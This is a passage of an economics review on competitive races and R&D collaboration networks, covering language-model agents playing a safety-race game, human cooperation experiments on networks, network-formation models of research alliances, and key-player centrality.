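GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE about as often as people did, but its choices did not follow the rival's last move in the same way. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose UNSAFE at low risk and almost never did at high risk. Its rival's last move seemed to predict its choices well only because the rival was a copy of the same model facing the same risk. Matching the rival's last move is the strongest pattern in the human data, but it leaves most of people's behaviour unexplained. The statistical model predicted people's choices with 54 per cent accuracy when both choices count equally, where guessing gives 50.

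Races with three to five players used Han and colleagues' N-player payoffs with no chance of detection. The benefit per round was 4 for every group size, so SAFE became less profitable in larger groups. Three SAFE players would each earn 0.33 a round, while five would each have a negative payoff. This lower payoff and the wider dilemma zone in Han and colleagues' theory are both reasons to expect more UNSAFE play in larger groups.

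The models did not choose UNSAFE steadily more often as groups grew. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Only these two models played in larger groups, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Larger groups also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival.

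The effect of race position depended on the persona, a sentence in the instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, as a player trying to catch up would. With a risk-seeking persona, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues point out that UNSAFE players move faster, so the leaders may be the players who were already inclined to choose UNSAFE. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, but the persona had a large effect. When leading, it chose UNSAFE 3 per cent of the time with a cautious persona and 99 per cent with a risk-seeking one.

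Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 16.7 per cent of the time. If a model cannot work out who is ahead, its choices are not a response to being behind, even if they look like attempts to catch up.

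The wording of the game also affected the choices of the small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers replaced SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q, telling the same game as a different story changed the rate of UNSAFE play by up to 34 percentage points, but only when P stood for SAFE. The seven models in the table do not include this one, and they may follow the game better. Until someone checks, their choices show how they respond to a particular set of instructions and provide little evidence about how companies treat their rivals.

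### People on networks

Experiments on cooperation have tested more directly whether people copy successful neighbours. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an unequal network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, players chose to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

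Simulations in which players copy successful neighbours predicted high cooperation, especially on the unequal network. But cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, in nearly the same way on both networks. In a second part of the experiment, players got new neighbours every round, and cooperation started low and stayed low.

The players' choices explain why the network made no difference. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. After defecting, they responded less clearly, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had. The payoffs shown on screen did not help predict their choices. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had seen the same "moody" conditional cooperation on a smaller lattice. *Human behavior in Prisoner's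 Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated the observed mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody players, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

This result may not apply to hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players each neighbour's payoff per link instead of its total, so players could not see a hub's large total income, which attracts imitators in the race simulations. Simulated hubs also lose most of their influence when players compare payoffs per link, so the equal cooperation on the two networks does not rule out copying by itself. The absence of any response to payoffs is stronger evidence against copying. The network also contained few players with many links, and the most connected player had 16 neighbours, compared with 60 or more for the biggest hubs in the race simulations.

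Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion about networks in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They arranged players in a ring, each with k neighbours. A cooperator paid a cost c per neighbour to give each one a benefit b. Evolutionary theory predicts that cooperation will last on a fixed network if b/c is greater than k.

The first experiment involved 109 students, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation remained stable over 50 rounds when neighbours stayed the same, but declined when the researchers reshuffled the ring after every round. A second experiment with 1,163 people online tested all nine combinations of 2, 4 and 6 for b/c and for k. In the later rounds, cooperation stabilised where b/c was greater than k and continued to decline elsewhere. Cooperators formed clusters only where that condition held.

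Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments failed to find a benefit because they did not meet this condition. In one of these, Suri and Watts (2011), *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, the shape of the network had no significant effect on contributions among groups of 24 people. Everyone had five neighbours, and Rand and colleagues put the effective ratio of benefit to cost at 2.67. In later experiments, Suri and Watts added artificial players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. These players resemble the committed players in the race simulations, but none could be a hub if everyone had the same number of links.

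The large 2012 experiment did meet the condition, at least for the average player, and cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues respond that it included only one group on each type of network, and that its participants, high-school students, may have experimented more. The second point is speculative, but the first is a real weakness. Players influence one another, so 1,229 people on two networks provide only two independent observations of how a network develops.

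The ring experiments do not show that people copied successful neighbours either, although everyone could see their neighbours' total payoffs. If b/c is greater than k, a single cooperating neighbour is enough to cover a cooperator's costs, so the same result would appear if people simply cooperated as long as they did not lose by it. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* offers another explanation. Simulated players who adjusted their behaviour according to their own past results cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when b/c = 6 and k = 2, but not when b/c = 2.

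The condition gives little reason to expect SAFE behaviour to survive on networks without hubs. For a general Prisoner's Dilemma, Rand and colleagues require k, the number of neighbours, to be less than (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S). In the race, two SAFE players each get R and two UNSAFE players each get P. When a SAFE player meets an UNSAFE one, the SAFE player gets S and the UNSAFE player gets T. With the early-regime payoffs at a disaster probability of 0.5, the limit is 86.55/61.05, or about 1.4, so the condition fails for anyone with two or more neighbours. The limit rises to about 3.1 at a disaster probability of 0.66, where the race stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma. That is still too low for players with four neighbours, which fits the weak effect of the lattice in the race simulations.

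People cooperate more if they can choose their neighbours. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation remained high when players could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and formed new links with cooperators, but failed when they could seldom change them. Companies can change their research partners in this way, but not their competitors. However, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that selfishness remained contagious even when players could change partners, and suggested that cooperators were retaliating against selfish neighbours.

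### What a hub could still do

None of these experiments measured a hub's influence on a race. The people who raced had one rival each, the language models all raced one another, and the network experiments had no finish line or prize. But the results allow a rough estimate of how a hub could affect a race if players matched their rivals or tried to catch up instead of copying success.

Suppose that players respond to the share of their neighbours who were UNSAFE, and that a rise in this share from none to all adds 0.6 to their log-odds of choosing UNSAFE, as in the races between pairs. A hub has 60 neighbours, each with one other neighbour. If the hub switches from UNSAFE to SAFE, each neighbour's log-odds fall by half of 0.6, or 0.3. This would lower a neighbour's chance of choosing UNSAFE from 58 per cent to about 51 per cent, so four or five fewer of the 60 would be UNSAFE in any round.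 For players one link further away, the chance would fall by only about half a percentage point. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.6, the two falls would be about 12 points and 1.5 points. In both cases the hub's influence fades quickly with distance, whereas in the late-regime simulations a single committed hub usually made everyone SAFE.

Players might match their neighbours' behaviour more strongly than this. In the extreme case, each player who reconsiders copies what a randomly chosen neighbour did. The chance that one player's behaviour eventually spreads to everyone is then its number of links divided by twice the total number of links in the network. With 1,000 players and 2,000 links, the chance is 60/4,000, or 1.5 per cent, for a hub with 60 links, and 0.05 per cent for a player with two. The hub is 30 times as likely to have its behaviour spread to everyone, but it still usually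 ends up adopting behaviour that began with another player.

A committed hub could have more influence under exact matching. Because the hub never changes its behaviour, SAFE could not die out, and everyone would eventually choose SAFE if nobody changed behaviour spontaneously. But in Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated still switched to defection 5 per cent of the time where the condition for lasting cooperation held, and 14 per cent of the time where it did not.

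Matching also removes the difference between a SAFE and an UNSAFE hub. Players who match ignore income, so an UNSAFE hub would keep its influence even when disaster was very likely. Subsidizing a careful hub would not attract followers either, because other players would respond only to what the hub did.

If players try to catch up, a hub's speed matters most. An UNSAFE hub gains half a step per round on every SAFE neighbour, so after ten rounds it is five steps ahead in up to 60 races. If the estimate from the human experiment held for a gap that large, the odds that each of these neighbours would turn UNSAFE would be about 4.4 times as high as in a level race, raising the chance from 50 to 81 per cent. Because the gap grows over time, a small effect per step could become larger than the effect of matching. However, the estimate is fragile, and gaps of this size were rare in races that lasted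 about ten rounds. A hub committed to SAFE would put no such pressure on neighbours with the same speed, but it could not protect them from their other rivals.

But a careful hub might not be slow. Among the battery firms, A's research agreements make it much faster than E, so A could take every precaution and still be ahead. Rivals who copied A because of its success would become more careful too, while those who wanted to catch up would have a reason to cut corners.

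## Why rivals collaborate, and which networks result

Three competitors have agreed to share test results with Firm A, which makes it faster and a stronger rival to each of them. Economists who study collaboration links ask when such an agreement is profitable, and which network forms once every firm has signed the agreements it wants.

### What one agreement does

Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, studied the effect of a single link. Each link lowers both partners' cost of making a unit of the product by a fixed amount, γ. The firms then sell identical products under Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. If firm i has ηi links, it produces

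qi = [M + nγηi − γ(sum of all other firms' links)]/(n + 1),

where M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost of a firm without links. A firm's profit, before the cost of its links, is the square of its output.

Suppose the five battery firms are already selling batteries, with M = 100 and γ = 6. Without agreements, each produces 16.7 units and earns 278. If B and C sign an agreement, B's lower cost raises its output by 5, and C's lower cost reduces it by 1. Each partner's profit rises to 427. The other three firms each produce 2 units less and earn 215. Total output rises by 2, so customers pay less.

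To predict which networks last, economists usually apply pairwise stability, a criterion that Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky proposed in 1996. A network is pairwise stable if no firm gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked firms would both agree to form one. The criterion treats the two cases differently because a firm can end an agreement alone but needs the other firm's consent to start one. In Goyal and Joshi's model, any two unlinked firms gain from an agreement if links cost almost nothing, so the only stable network is the complete one, in which every firm is linked to every other.

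That result depends on the market. If customers all buy from the cheapest seller, a firm earns a profit only if its costs are strictly the lowest. The lowest-cost firm's partners then gain nothing from collaborating, and only the network with no links is stable. Goyal and Joshi treat this as an extreme case, because even slight differences between products restore the incentive to collaborate. Billand, Bravard and colleagues (2013) found another exception in *Networks of Collaboration in Multi-market Oligopolies*. When firms compete in several markets, a link that helps a firm in one can hurt it in another, so forming every link may no longer be profitable.

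### When partners choose their own effort

A fixed saving per link leaves out the research that produces it. In the model of Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001), in *R&D Networks*, firms choose their links, then their research effort, then their output. Firm i's unit cost is

ci = c̄ − ei − (sum of its partners' efforts),

where c̄ is the cost before any research and ei is the firm's own effort, for which it pays φei². Results pass only between direct partners.

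If every firm has k partners, the equilibrium effort is

e = (n − k)M/[φ(n + 1)² − (n − k)(k + 1)].

*R&D networks with heterogenous firms* (Zirulia, 2005) works through the case of four firms. The table uses φ = 1 and M = 100. Welfare is the firms' total profit plus the benefit to customers.

| Partners per firm | Effort per firm | Fall in unit cost | Profit per firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
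| 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 204 | 5,351 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 443 | 7,313 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 582 | 7,867 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 544 | 6,712 |

Firms put in less research effort as they add partners, because their research also helps those partners compete against them. An extra unit of effort raises a firm's own output by (n − k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms and k is the number of partners the firm has. With four firms, that is 0.8 for a firm working alone and 0.2 for a firm with three partners. When all four are partners, each has access to everyone's research, but they do so little that their costs fall no further than if each had worked alone. Their profits are still much higher than without agreements, because they spend less on research to get the same cost reduction.

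Zirulia also attributes the decline to firms cutting their own research because they can use their partners' results. The equations do not support this explanation well. A partner's effort makes a firm larger, and a larger firm gains more from each unit of cost reduction, so it does more research. The decline seems to come from rivalry. If the four firms sold in separate markets, effort would be M/(4φ − k − 1), which rises with the number of partners. With φ = 2, it would be 14.3 for a firm working alone and 25 for a firm with three partners. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez found that without rivalry the complete network is stable and best for firms and customers.

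*The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks* examines the cases between these extremes, and finds that effort rises with links when competition is weak and falls when products are close substitutes. How firms organise research also matters. In *Hybrid R&D*, Goyal, Konovalov and Moraga-Gonzalez modelled firms that run their own projects alongside joint ones, and found that investment per project can rise with the number of links.

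### Stable but not best

When each of the four firms has two partners, the links form a ring and each firm earns 582, more than in any other row of the table. But two firms on opposite sides of the ring can raise their profits to 803 each by signing an agreement, which reduces the other two firms' profits to 359 each. Those two can then recover to 544 each by signing an agreement of their own, which completes the network. Each agreement benefits the pair that signs it, yet all four firms end up earning less than they did in the ring. No firm will then cut a link on its own, because its profit would fall from 544 to 359.

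Pairwise stability covers only changes to one link at a time. If all four firms could renegotiate together, they would all prefer the ring. Zirulia also tested strong stability, which requires that no group of any size can rearrange its links to its members' advantage. The complete network of four firms very rarely met this condition.

With three firms, exclusion becomes possible. The same formulas, with φ = 1 and M = 100, give the following results.

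| Network | Profits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 414 each | 5,503 |
| One pair, one outsider | 1,875 for each partner, 0 for the outsider | 8,750 |
| Star: one firm with two partners | 1,605 for the hub, 571 for each partner | 7,408 |
| Complete | 888 each | 6,923 |

The two partners in a pair work so hard to cut their costs that the outsider produces nothing. The outsider would like to join, but accepting it would reduce a partner's profit from 1,875 to 1,605, so the pair is stable. The complete network is also stable, but the star is not, because its two outer firms would sign an agreement with each other.

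In their working paper, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) noted that agreements can drive rivals out in this way. Customers gain in this example even though a seller disappears, because the two remaining firms produce more than all three would in the complete network. However, the exclusion depends on the cost of research. If research cost twice as much, the outsider would survive and earn 422. An agreement between the outsider and one of the partners would then raise that partner's profit from 803 to 1,025 and the outsider's to 592, so the pair would not remain exclusive.

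### When links are expensive

Research agreements also take money and staff. Goyal and Joshi again assumed that each link cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed amount, but had each partner pay f for every link. The outcome depends on increasing returns. A firm with more links sells more units, so the same saving per unit makes its next link worth more. In the battery example, if A signs with its four competitors in turn, its gross profit rises by 149, 181, 213 and 245.

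Any two firms that each find at least one link worth its cost will therefore also want a link with each other. So all firms with links must belong to a single group whose members are all linked to one another, and the remaining firms have no links. Goyal and Joshi call this group a dominant group. For the five battery firms, with M = 100 and γ = 6, Goyal and Joshi's conditions imply the following group sizes.

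| Cost of a link to each partner | Size of a stable group |
|---|---|
| Below 53 | 5 |
| 53 to 101 | 4 or 5 |
| 101 to 133 | 3 or 4 |
| 133 to 149 | 2 or 3 |
| Above 149 | No links |

The firms start out identical, so nothing about a firm itself determines whether it ends up in the group. Goyal and Joshi point out that this gives firms a reason to form links early, before others fill the places. In larger industries, only medium-sized groups survive when link costs are near the top of the range, because members of a small group gain too little from their links and members of a large one face too many strong competitors. The size of the group therefore does not shrink steadily as links become more expensive.

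A dominant group has no hub, since all its members have the same number of links. Hubs appear when firms can pay one another to collaborate. Suppose a link costs each firm 140 and A is the centre of a star with four partners. A partner's link raises its gross profit by only 101, so it would leave unless A paid it at least 39. A can afford this because its four links add 789 to its gross profit and cost it 560. After paying the partners about 155 in total, it still has 75 more than it would have alone. The other firms will not link to each other, because a link would cost each of them 140 and raise its gross profit by only 133.

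With payments, the star is stable for these firms when a link costs between 133 and 149. Some larger networks with several overlapping hubs can also be stable. Goyal and Joshi (2003) concluded in the published version that firms use collaboration to gain a competitive advantage. In the star, for example, A starts out identical to the other firms but ends up producing more than twice as much as any of them.

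### Partners of unequal ability

Real research partners differ in ability. *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2026) extends Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model by giving each firm a productivity θi between 0 and 1, so that effort ei lowers unit costs by θiei. Forming a link costs nothing in the model.

If two firms share results and have the same other partners, they end up with the same unit costs and sell the same amount. But the more productive firm does more research and pays for it, so it earns less than its partner. Without the link, it would earn more than the other firm. The less productive firm therefore gains more from the link, and if the productivity gap is wide enough, the more productive firm will refuse it.

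Suppose there are four firms, two with productivity 1 and two with productivity 0.4, with φ = 4 and M = 100. In the complete network, the more productive firms earn 415 each and the weaker firms earn 419 each. This network is unstable because a more productive firm can raise its profit to 419 by cutting its link with a weaker firm, whose profit then falls to 363. The network is stable when the two more productive firms are linked only to each other, and so are the two weaker firms.

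If the weaker firms' productivity rises to 0.7, the productive firms gain from linking with them, so the pairs are no longer stable and the complete network becomes stable. Each productive firm's effort falls from 3.6 to 1.0 because its research now helps three competitors. Welfare falls from 5,122 to 5,087, although no firm has become worse at research. Heydari and colleagues call this the productivity puzzle.

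The fall is less than 1 per cent in this example, so only its direction is surprising. Both networks are also stable over a range of productivity gaps, and the model does not predict which one firms would form. Heydari and colleagues describe a second version of the puzzle in which firms stay grouped by ability. As the share of highly productive firms grows, welfare first rises and then falls, because these firms crowd one another out.

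They proved that wide gaps make the complete network unstable, but they relied on computer simulations of a few firms for most of the other results and left empirical tests to future work. A government subsidy for weak laboratories may change who works with whom, and the effect of that change could outweigh the subsidy's direct benefit.

### When only one firm can win

In all these markets except the one with extreme price competition, several firms can make money at once. In a patent race, however, a firm loses if its partner wins.

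With fixed research budgets, firms can still gain from links. In the battery example, before any agreements, each firm has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, and an agreement again adds 0.05 to both partners' rates. If B and C sign one, each has a 25 per cent chance of winning instead of 20, and the others' chances fall to about 17 per cent. If all ten pairs sign, every firm's chance returns to 20 per cent, but the expected wait falls from two years to eight months. In general, a firm gains from another such link as long as its own rate is less than half the sum of the total rate and the discount rate. Equal competitors will therefore keep signing agreements, while a firm that is far ahead of all the others combined may refuse. The best-connected firm gains least from another link here, whereas it gains most under Cournot competition.

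This agrees with earlier work on races. Goyal and Joshi showed in 2006 that only the complete network is stable in a patent race with fixed research budgets and cheap links, as Marinucci and Vergote explain in *Endogenous network formation in patent contests and its role as a barrier to entry* (2009). In Sumit Joshi's 2008 model, groups of firms choose their effort jointly and share the prize. When joining a group is cheap, only a coalition of the whole industry is stable. Such a coalition removes the race, whereas partners in a network remain rivals and the winner keeps the prize.

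Marinucci and Vergote let firms choose both their links and their individual efforts. They modelled the contest as an all-pay auction, in which every firm pays for its research and the one that spends most wins. Links do not speed up research in this model. They make the patent more valuable to the winner, perhaps because it has learned how to produce more cheaply. Each firm privately learns what the patent is worth to it, a random amount between zero and a ceiling that every link multiplies by a factor a. With N firms, a firm does no research at all if

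(its ceiling) × (sum of 1/ceiling over its rivals) < N − 2.

Suppose four battery firms are all linked to one another and a fifth, E, has no links. E's ceiling is 1. Each rival has three links, and each link multiplies its ceiling by a, so its ceiling is a³. E drops out if 4/a³ is less than 3, which happens when each link raises the ceiling by more than about 10 per cent. If links add between 10 and 14 per cent, a single agreement would bring E back into the contest. Above 14 per cent, one agreement is not enough, so E has no reason to pay for it and the group of four is stable.

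The complete network is stable too, as long as links cost little. If an unlinked firm's ceiling is 100 and each link adds 15 per cent, each firm expects to earn about 5.8 in the complete network. With E excluded, the other four expect 7.6 each, and the industry's total profit is also slightly higher. In the published version, Marinucci and Vergote (2011) kept the main conclusion that agreements to share knowledge but not the prize can still act as a barrier to entry. They also showed that sometimes no network is safe from renegotiation by groups of firms.

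Goyal and Joshi (2000) reach a similar result more simply. If only the firms with the lowest costs can win the patent, the stable networks are exactly those with one fully linked group of at least three firms and no other links. A group of two is too small, because two outsiders could match it by signing one agreement. With five firms, 16 of the 1,024 possible networks are stable.

Whether a single prize leads to exclusion depends on the model. In the race with fixed budgets, an outsider always has some chance of winning, and one more link always improves it. In the other two models, a firm that is too far behind has too little chance of winning to justify the spending, and one more link may not change that. Exclusion is therefore more plausible where a small advantage nearly guarantees victory than where luck plays a large part.

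### Secrecy, openness and a threshold

A firm does not always choose exactly who learns from it, because engineers talk at conferences, change jobs and pass on what they have heard. Dasaratha (2023), in *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation*, modelled an industry with many firms, each of which may discover one idea. A new technology combines k ideas, and a firm profits from it only if one of those ideas is its own and no other firm knows all k.

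Each firm chooses how much to invest in finding its idea and how open to be, with openness measured by a number q between 0 and 1. The chance that firm i learns from firm j is qi × qj, and j has the same chance of learning from i. A firm that learns another's idea may also learn everything the other has picked up from third parties. Openness brings in ideas from firms beyond direct contacts, but it increases the risk that others will learn everything the firm knows.

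If firms always pass on everything they learn, an idea can spread widely only when an average of more than one firm learns from each firm. If the average is 0.8, an idea reaches about five firms, including its inventor, whether the industry has a thousand firms or a million. If the average is 1.2, an idea has a 31 per cent chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 31 per cent of all firms.

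Dasaratha's main result is that firms' own choices bring the industry to this threshold. If a technology combines three ideas, a firm that has learned four ideas from others can combine its own with two of them in 6 ways. A new contact with four different ideas raises that number to 28, while a contact with the same four leaves it at 6. Connections are therefore more valuable in a sparse network, where contacts usually know different things, than in a dense one, where they mostly know the same things.

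When learners always pass everything on, a firm that expects x others to learn from it has a chance of about e^(−x) of keeping its knowledge to itself. In a sparse network, the firm's best choice of x is between 1 and 2, so firms become more open. In a dense network, where a share s of firms has access to the widely shared ideas, one contact with that access is enough, and the best choice is ln(1 + s)/s, which is always below 1. If the average x is 1.2, each firm would prefer 0.87. Firms therefore move towards x = 1 whether the network starts out sparse or dense.

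Settling at this threshold is inefficient for an industry. With slightly more interaction, ideas would spread widely and firms could combine far more of them. Competition would also increase, which might discourage investment, but Dasaratha shows that the welfare gain still grows without limit as the number of firms increases. Research subsidies have little effect at the threshold because the ideas they produce do not spread. Broad subsidies for interaction also fail because firms respond by becoming more secretive.

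Public innovators can move the industry past the threshold. These are researchers, such as government-funded academics, who have no profits to protect and so no reason to keep secrets. They learn from one firm and pass the ideas to another, so ideas keep circulating even if private firms respond by becoming more secretive.

A patent makes it less risky for a firm to be open, but other firms gain less from learning an idea they are not allowed to use. If firms share only their own ideas, patents can stop useful exchange altogether. If they also pass on ideas they have learned from others, patent holders can act as intermediaries, much as public innovators do, and the best policy is often to grant patents for only a very small fraction of ideas.

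The threshold result depends on competition eliminating the profit from a technology as soon as a second firm knows all its ideas. If firms still earn something after others catch up, for example because they were first to market, they have less reason to keep secrets and the network settles above the threshold.

### Hubs, incentives and efficiency

In these models, a hub can form through payments, as when A keeps its partners in the star, or through differences in ability. In Heydari and colleagues' simulations with six firms, some stable networks contain one or two highly productive firms with links to everyone, but a less productive firm never holds this position. *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes* extends the idea to large industries, where the number of links per firm follows a power law if research productivity does. A scale-free network of alliances could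 therefore reflect unequal ability rather than any advantage of arriving early.

However, the shape of a network is weak evidence about how it formed. *A Game Theoretic Perspective on Network Topologies* (Lichter, Griffin and Friesz, 2011) showed that, with suitable costs and payoffs, self-interested firms can form a stable network with any distribution of links. Someone who observes a few large hubs would need to know the costs and payoffs of the links before concluding that payments, ability or something else produced the hubs.

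Hubs can be good for an industry. In *The efficiency and stability of R&D networks*, König, Battiston and colleagues (2012) studied firms that also benefit from their partners' partners. When links have an intermediate cost, the most efficient network is nested, meaning a poorly connected firm's partners are also partners of the better-connected firms. A few hubs then give every firm access to most of the industry's knowledge without the expense of linking every pair. But efficient networks are not stable in large industries.

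Stable networks can have too many links or too few. In Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model, rivals can sign too many agreements because each pair ignores the losses it causes others, and the extra links weaken everyone's research. In Dasaratha's model, firms interact too little because each ignores the benefit of passing ideas along. Goyal and Joshi found no such problem for many parameter values when links cost little and saved a fixed amount, since extra partners could not then reduce anyone's research effort. A competition authority that limits alliances would therefore help where firms form too many links and do harm where they form too few. To know which case it faced, the authority would have to find out whether partners cut their own research after signing an agreement, and how far the results spread beyond the partners.

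## Which firm matters most when research efforts reinforce each other

If firm A closed its laboratory, its partners B, C and D might do less research too, and in a larger network their other partners might then cut back as well. Economists have worked out how far such cuts spread and which firm's departure would reduce total research the most. They usually take the network of agreements as given, without explaining how it formed.

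### How effort spreads along links

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, studied players who each choose how much effort to make, and who gain more from effort when their partners also work hard. In the simplest version, firm i's payoff from effort xi is

αxi − ½βxi² + λxi(sum of its partners' efforts),

where α is the basic return on effort, β measures how steeply the cost rises, and λ is the strength of a link. One more unit of effort brings in α + λ(sum of partners' efforts) and costs βxi. The firm's best reply makes the two equal. If α and β are both 1, and a stands for λ/β, the best reply is

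xi = 1 + a(sum of its partners' efforts).

The agreements between A and its three partners form a star with A at the centre. If a is 0.2, each partner's effort is 1 plus a fifth of A's, and A's effort is 1 plus a fifth of the partners' total. These four equations have one solution, in which A's effort is 1.82 and each partner's is 1.36. The total is 5.91, compared with 4 without the agreements, when each firm's effort would be 1.

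A's effort of 1.82 is also a sum over paths in the network. A would choose 1 on its own. Its three links add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A's effort also raises its partners' efforts, which raise A's again, and the three paths that go out and back add 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Nine paths of length three add 0.07, and longer paths bring the total to 1.82. Sociologists call this sum Katz–Bonacich centrality. It counts all the paths that start at a player, including those that double back, and gives a path of length k the weight a^k. The vector of centralities is b = (I − aG)⁻¹1, where G has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix and the final 1 is a column of ones. Ballester and colleagues proved that equilibrium effort is proportional to this centrality.

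The sum is finite only if the weights shrink faster than the number of paths grows. The largest eigenvalue of G measures that growth, so a must be less than 1 divided by that eigenvalue. For the star, the eigenvalue is √3 and the limit is 0.58. For four firms all linked to one another, the limit is 0.33. Efforts rise steeply as a nears the limit. At a = 0.5, A's effort in the star would be 10 and the total 28. Above the limit, every increase in effort would set off a larger one and no equilibrium would exist. Real laboratories would run out of staff before effort grew that far, so the model is more credible when links are weak. Ballester and colleagues note that, for other payoff functions, centrality gives a first-order approximation of equilibrium effort.

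### The key player

If A leaves the star, each of its three partners reduces its effort from 1.36 to 1, and total effort falls from 5.91 to 3. A's own effort accounts for 1.82 of the 2.91 lost, and its partners' reductions account for the other 1.09. If B leaves instead, total effort falls by only 1.78, of which 0.42 comes from the other firms' reductions.

It is not necessary to solve the game again for every possible departure. Ballester and colleagues showed that the loss from removing player i is proportional to

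ci = bi²/mii,

where bi is the player's centrality and mii is the weighted number of paths that start and end at i, including the path of length zero. The key player is the one with the highest value. The formula counts every path that passes through i, because these are the paths that disappear. Each consists of a part that leads to i and a part that leads away from it, and bi counts the possibilities for each part. Multiplying the two counts some paths more than once if they visit i repeatedly, and dividing by mii corrects for this. In the star, mii is 1.14 for A, and 1.82²/1.14 is 2.91.

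In the star, the same firm has the most links, works hardest and is the key player. Ballester and colleagues gave an example where this is not so. Ten of the eleven players form two groups of five, with all members of a group linked to one another. The eleventh is a bridge linked to two members of each group. The bridge has four links, and each of its four neighbours has five.

| | Effort at a = 0.1 | Loss if removed | Effort at a = 0.2 | Loss if removed |
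|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Neighbour of the bridge | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Any other player | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The bridge's neighbours have more links and work harder at both link strengths. One of them is also the key player unless links are very strong. The bridge becomes the key player just above a = 0.19, close to this network's limit of 0.213, because effects then travel far enough for the connection between the groups to matter more. Even at 0.2, removing the bridge has only a 3 per cent larger effect than removing one of its neighbours. With weaker links, counting a firm's partners would be a reasonable guide to the key player in this network.

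The index also ranks firms only by the effect of losing each one alone. At a = 0.2, the bridge is the most damaging single firm to lose, but the most damaging pair to lose is one neighbour of the bridge from each group. A regulator who protected the bridge and then the next most important firm would therefore protect the wrong pair.

Ballester and colleagues also allowed for rivalry by subtracting γ times the total effort of all players from each player's return on effort. With γ = 0.1, total effort in the star falls from 5.91 to 3.71. Removing A now lowers the total by 1.41, and removing one of its partners lowers it by 0.79. These reductions are smaller than without rivalry, but the ranking is the same because every player affects every other equally as a rival. If firms compete with only some of the other players, the ranking can change.

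### Partners who are also rivals

König, Liu and Zenou (2019) allowed for this in *R&D Networks*, which shares its short title with Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's paper. Firms in their model sell in several markets. A firm's research lowers its own unit cost by one unit per unit of effort and each partner's by a. Within a market, each unit that a rival sells lowers the firm's price by ρ. If research costs a firm half the square of its effort, it chooses an effort equal to its output, and its output is

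qi = μi + a(sum of partners' outputs) − ρ(sum of rivals' outputs),

where μi is the gap between the highest price a customer would pay and the firm's cost before research. A partner in the same market appears in both sums.

In Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez's model, firms choose how much research to do before they choose output, and they often hold back because their research would strengthen partners who are also rivals. In König, Liu and Zenou's model, firms choose research and output at the same time, which removes this reason to hold back. Assuming simultaneous choices therefore makes links between firms look more favourable to research.

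The markets in which firms sell can change which firm matters most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a and ρ are both 0.2 and μi is 1 for every firm. Firm A and its three partners sell in one market, where A produces 1 and each partner produces 0.71. If A leaves, the partners lose its research but also a competitor. These two effects cancel exactly, so total output falls only by the 1 unit A produced. Another firm, F, has two partners, and all three sell in different markets. F produces 1.52 and each partner produces 1.30. If F leaves, each partner's output falls to 1 and total output falls by 2.13, more than twice the fall when A leaves, even though F has fewer partners.

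To estimate a and ρ, König, Liu and Zenou combined two databases of research alliances with the accounts of listed American firms. Their sample contains 1,186 firms and 1,010 collaborations between 1967 and 2006. They assumed that an alliance lasts five years and that a firm inherits the alliances of any firm it acquires. They measured output by a firm's sales, adjusted for prices, and treated firms in the same narrowly defined industry as rivals.

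Partners may grow together simply because both are doing well, so the study compared each firm with itself over time. To isolate one firm's influence on another, it used variation in partners' and rivals' past research spending and, in a second version, in their research tax credits.

| Estimate | Spillover from a partner (a) | Rivalry (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Using past research | 0.0106 (standard error 0.0051) | 0.0189 (0.0028) |
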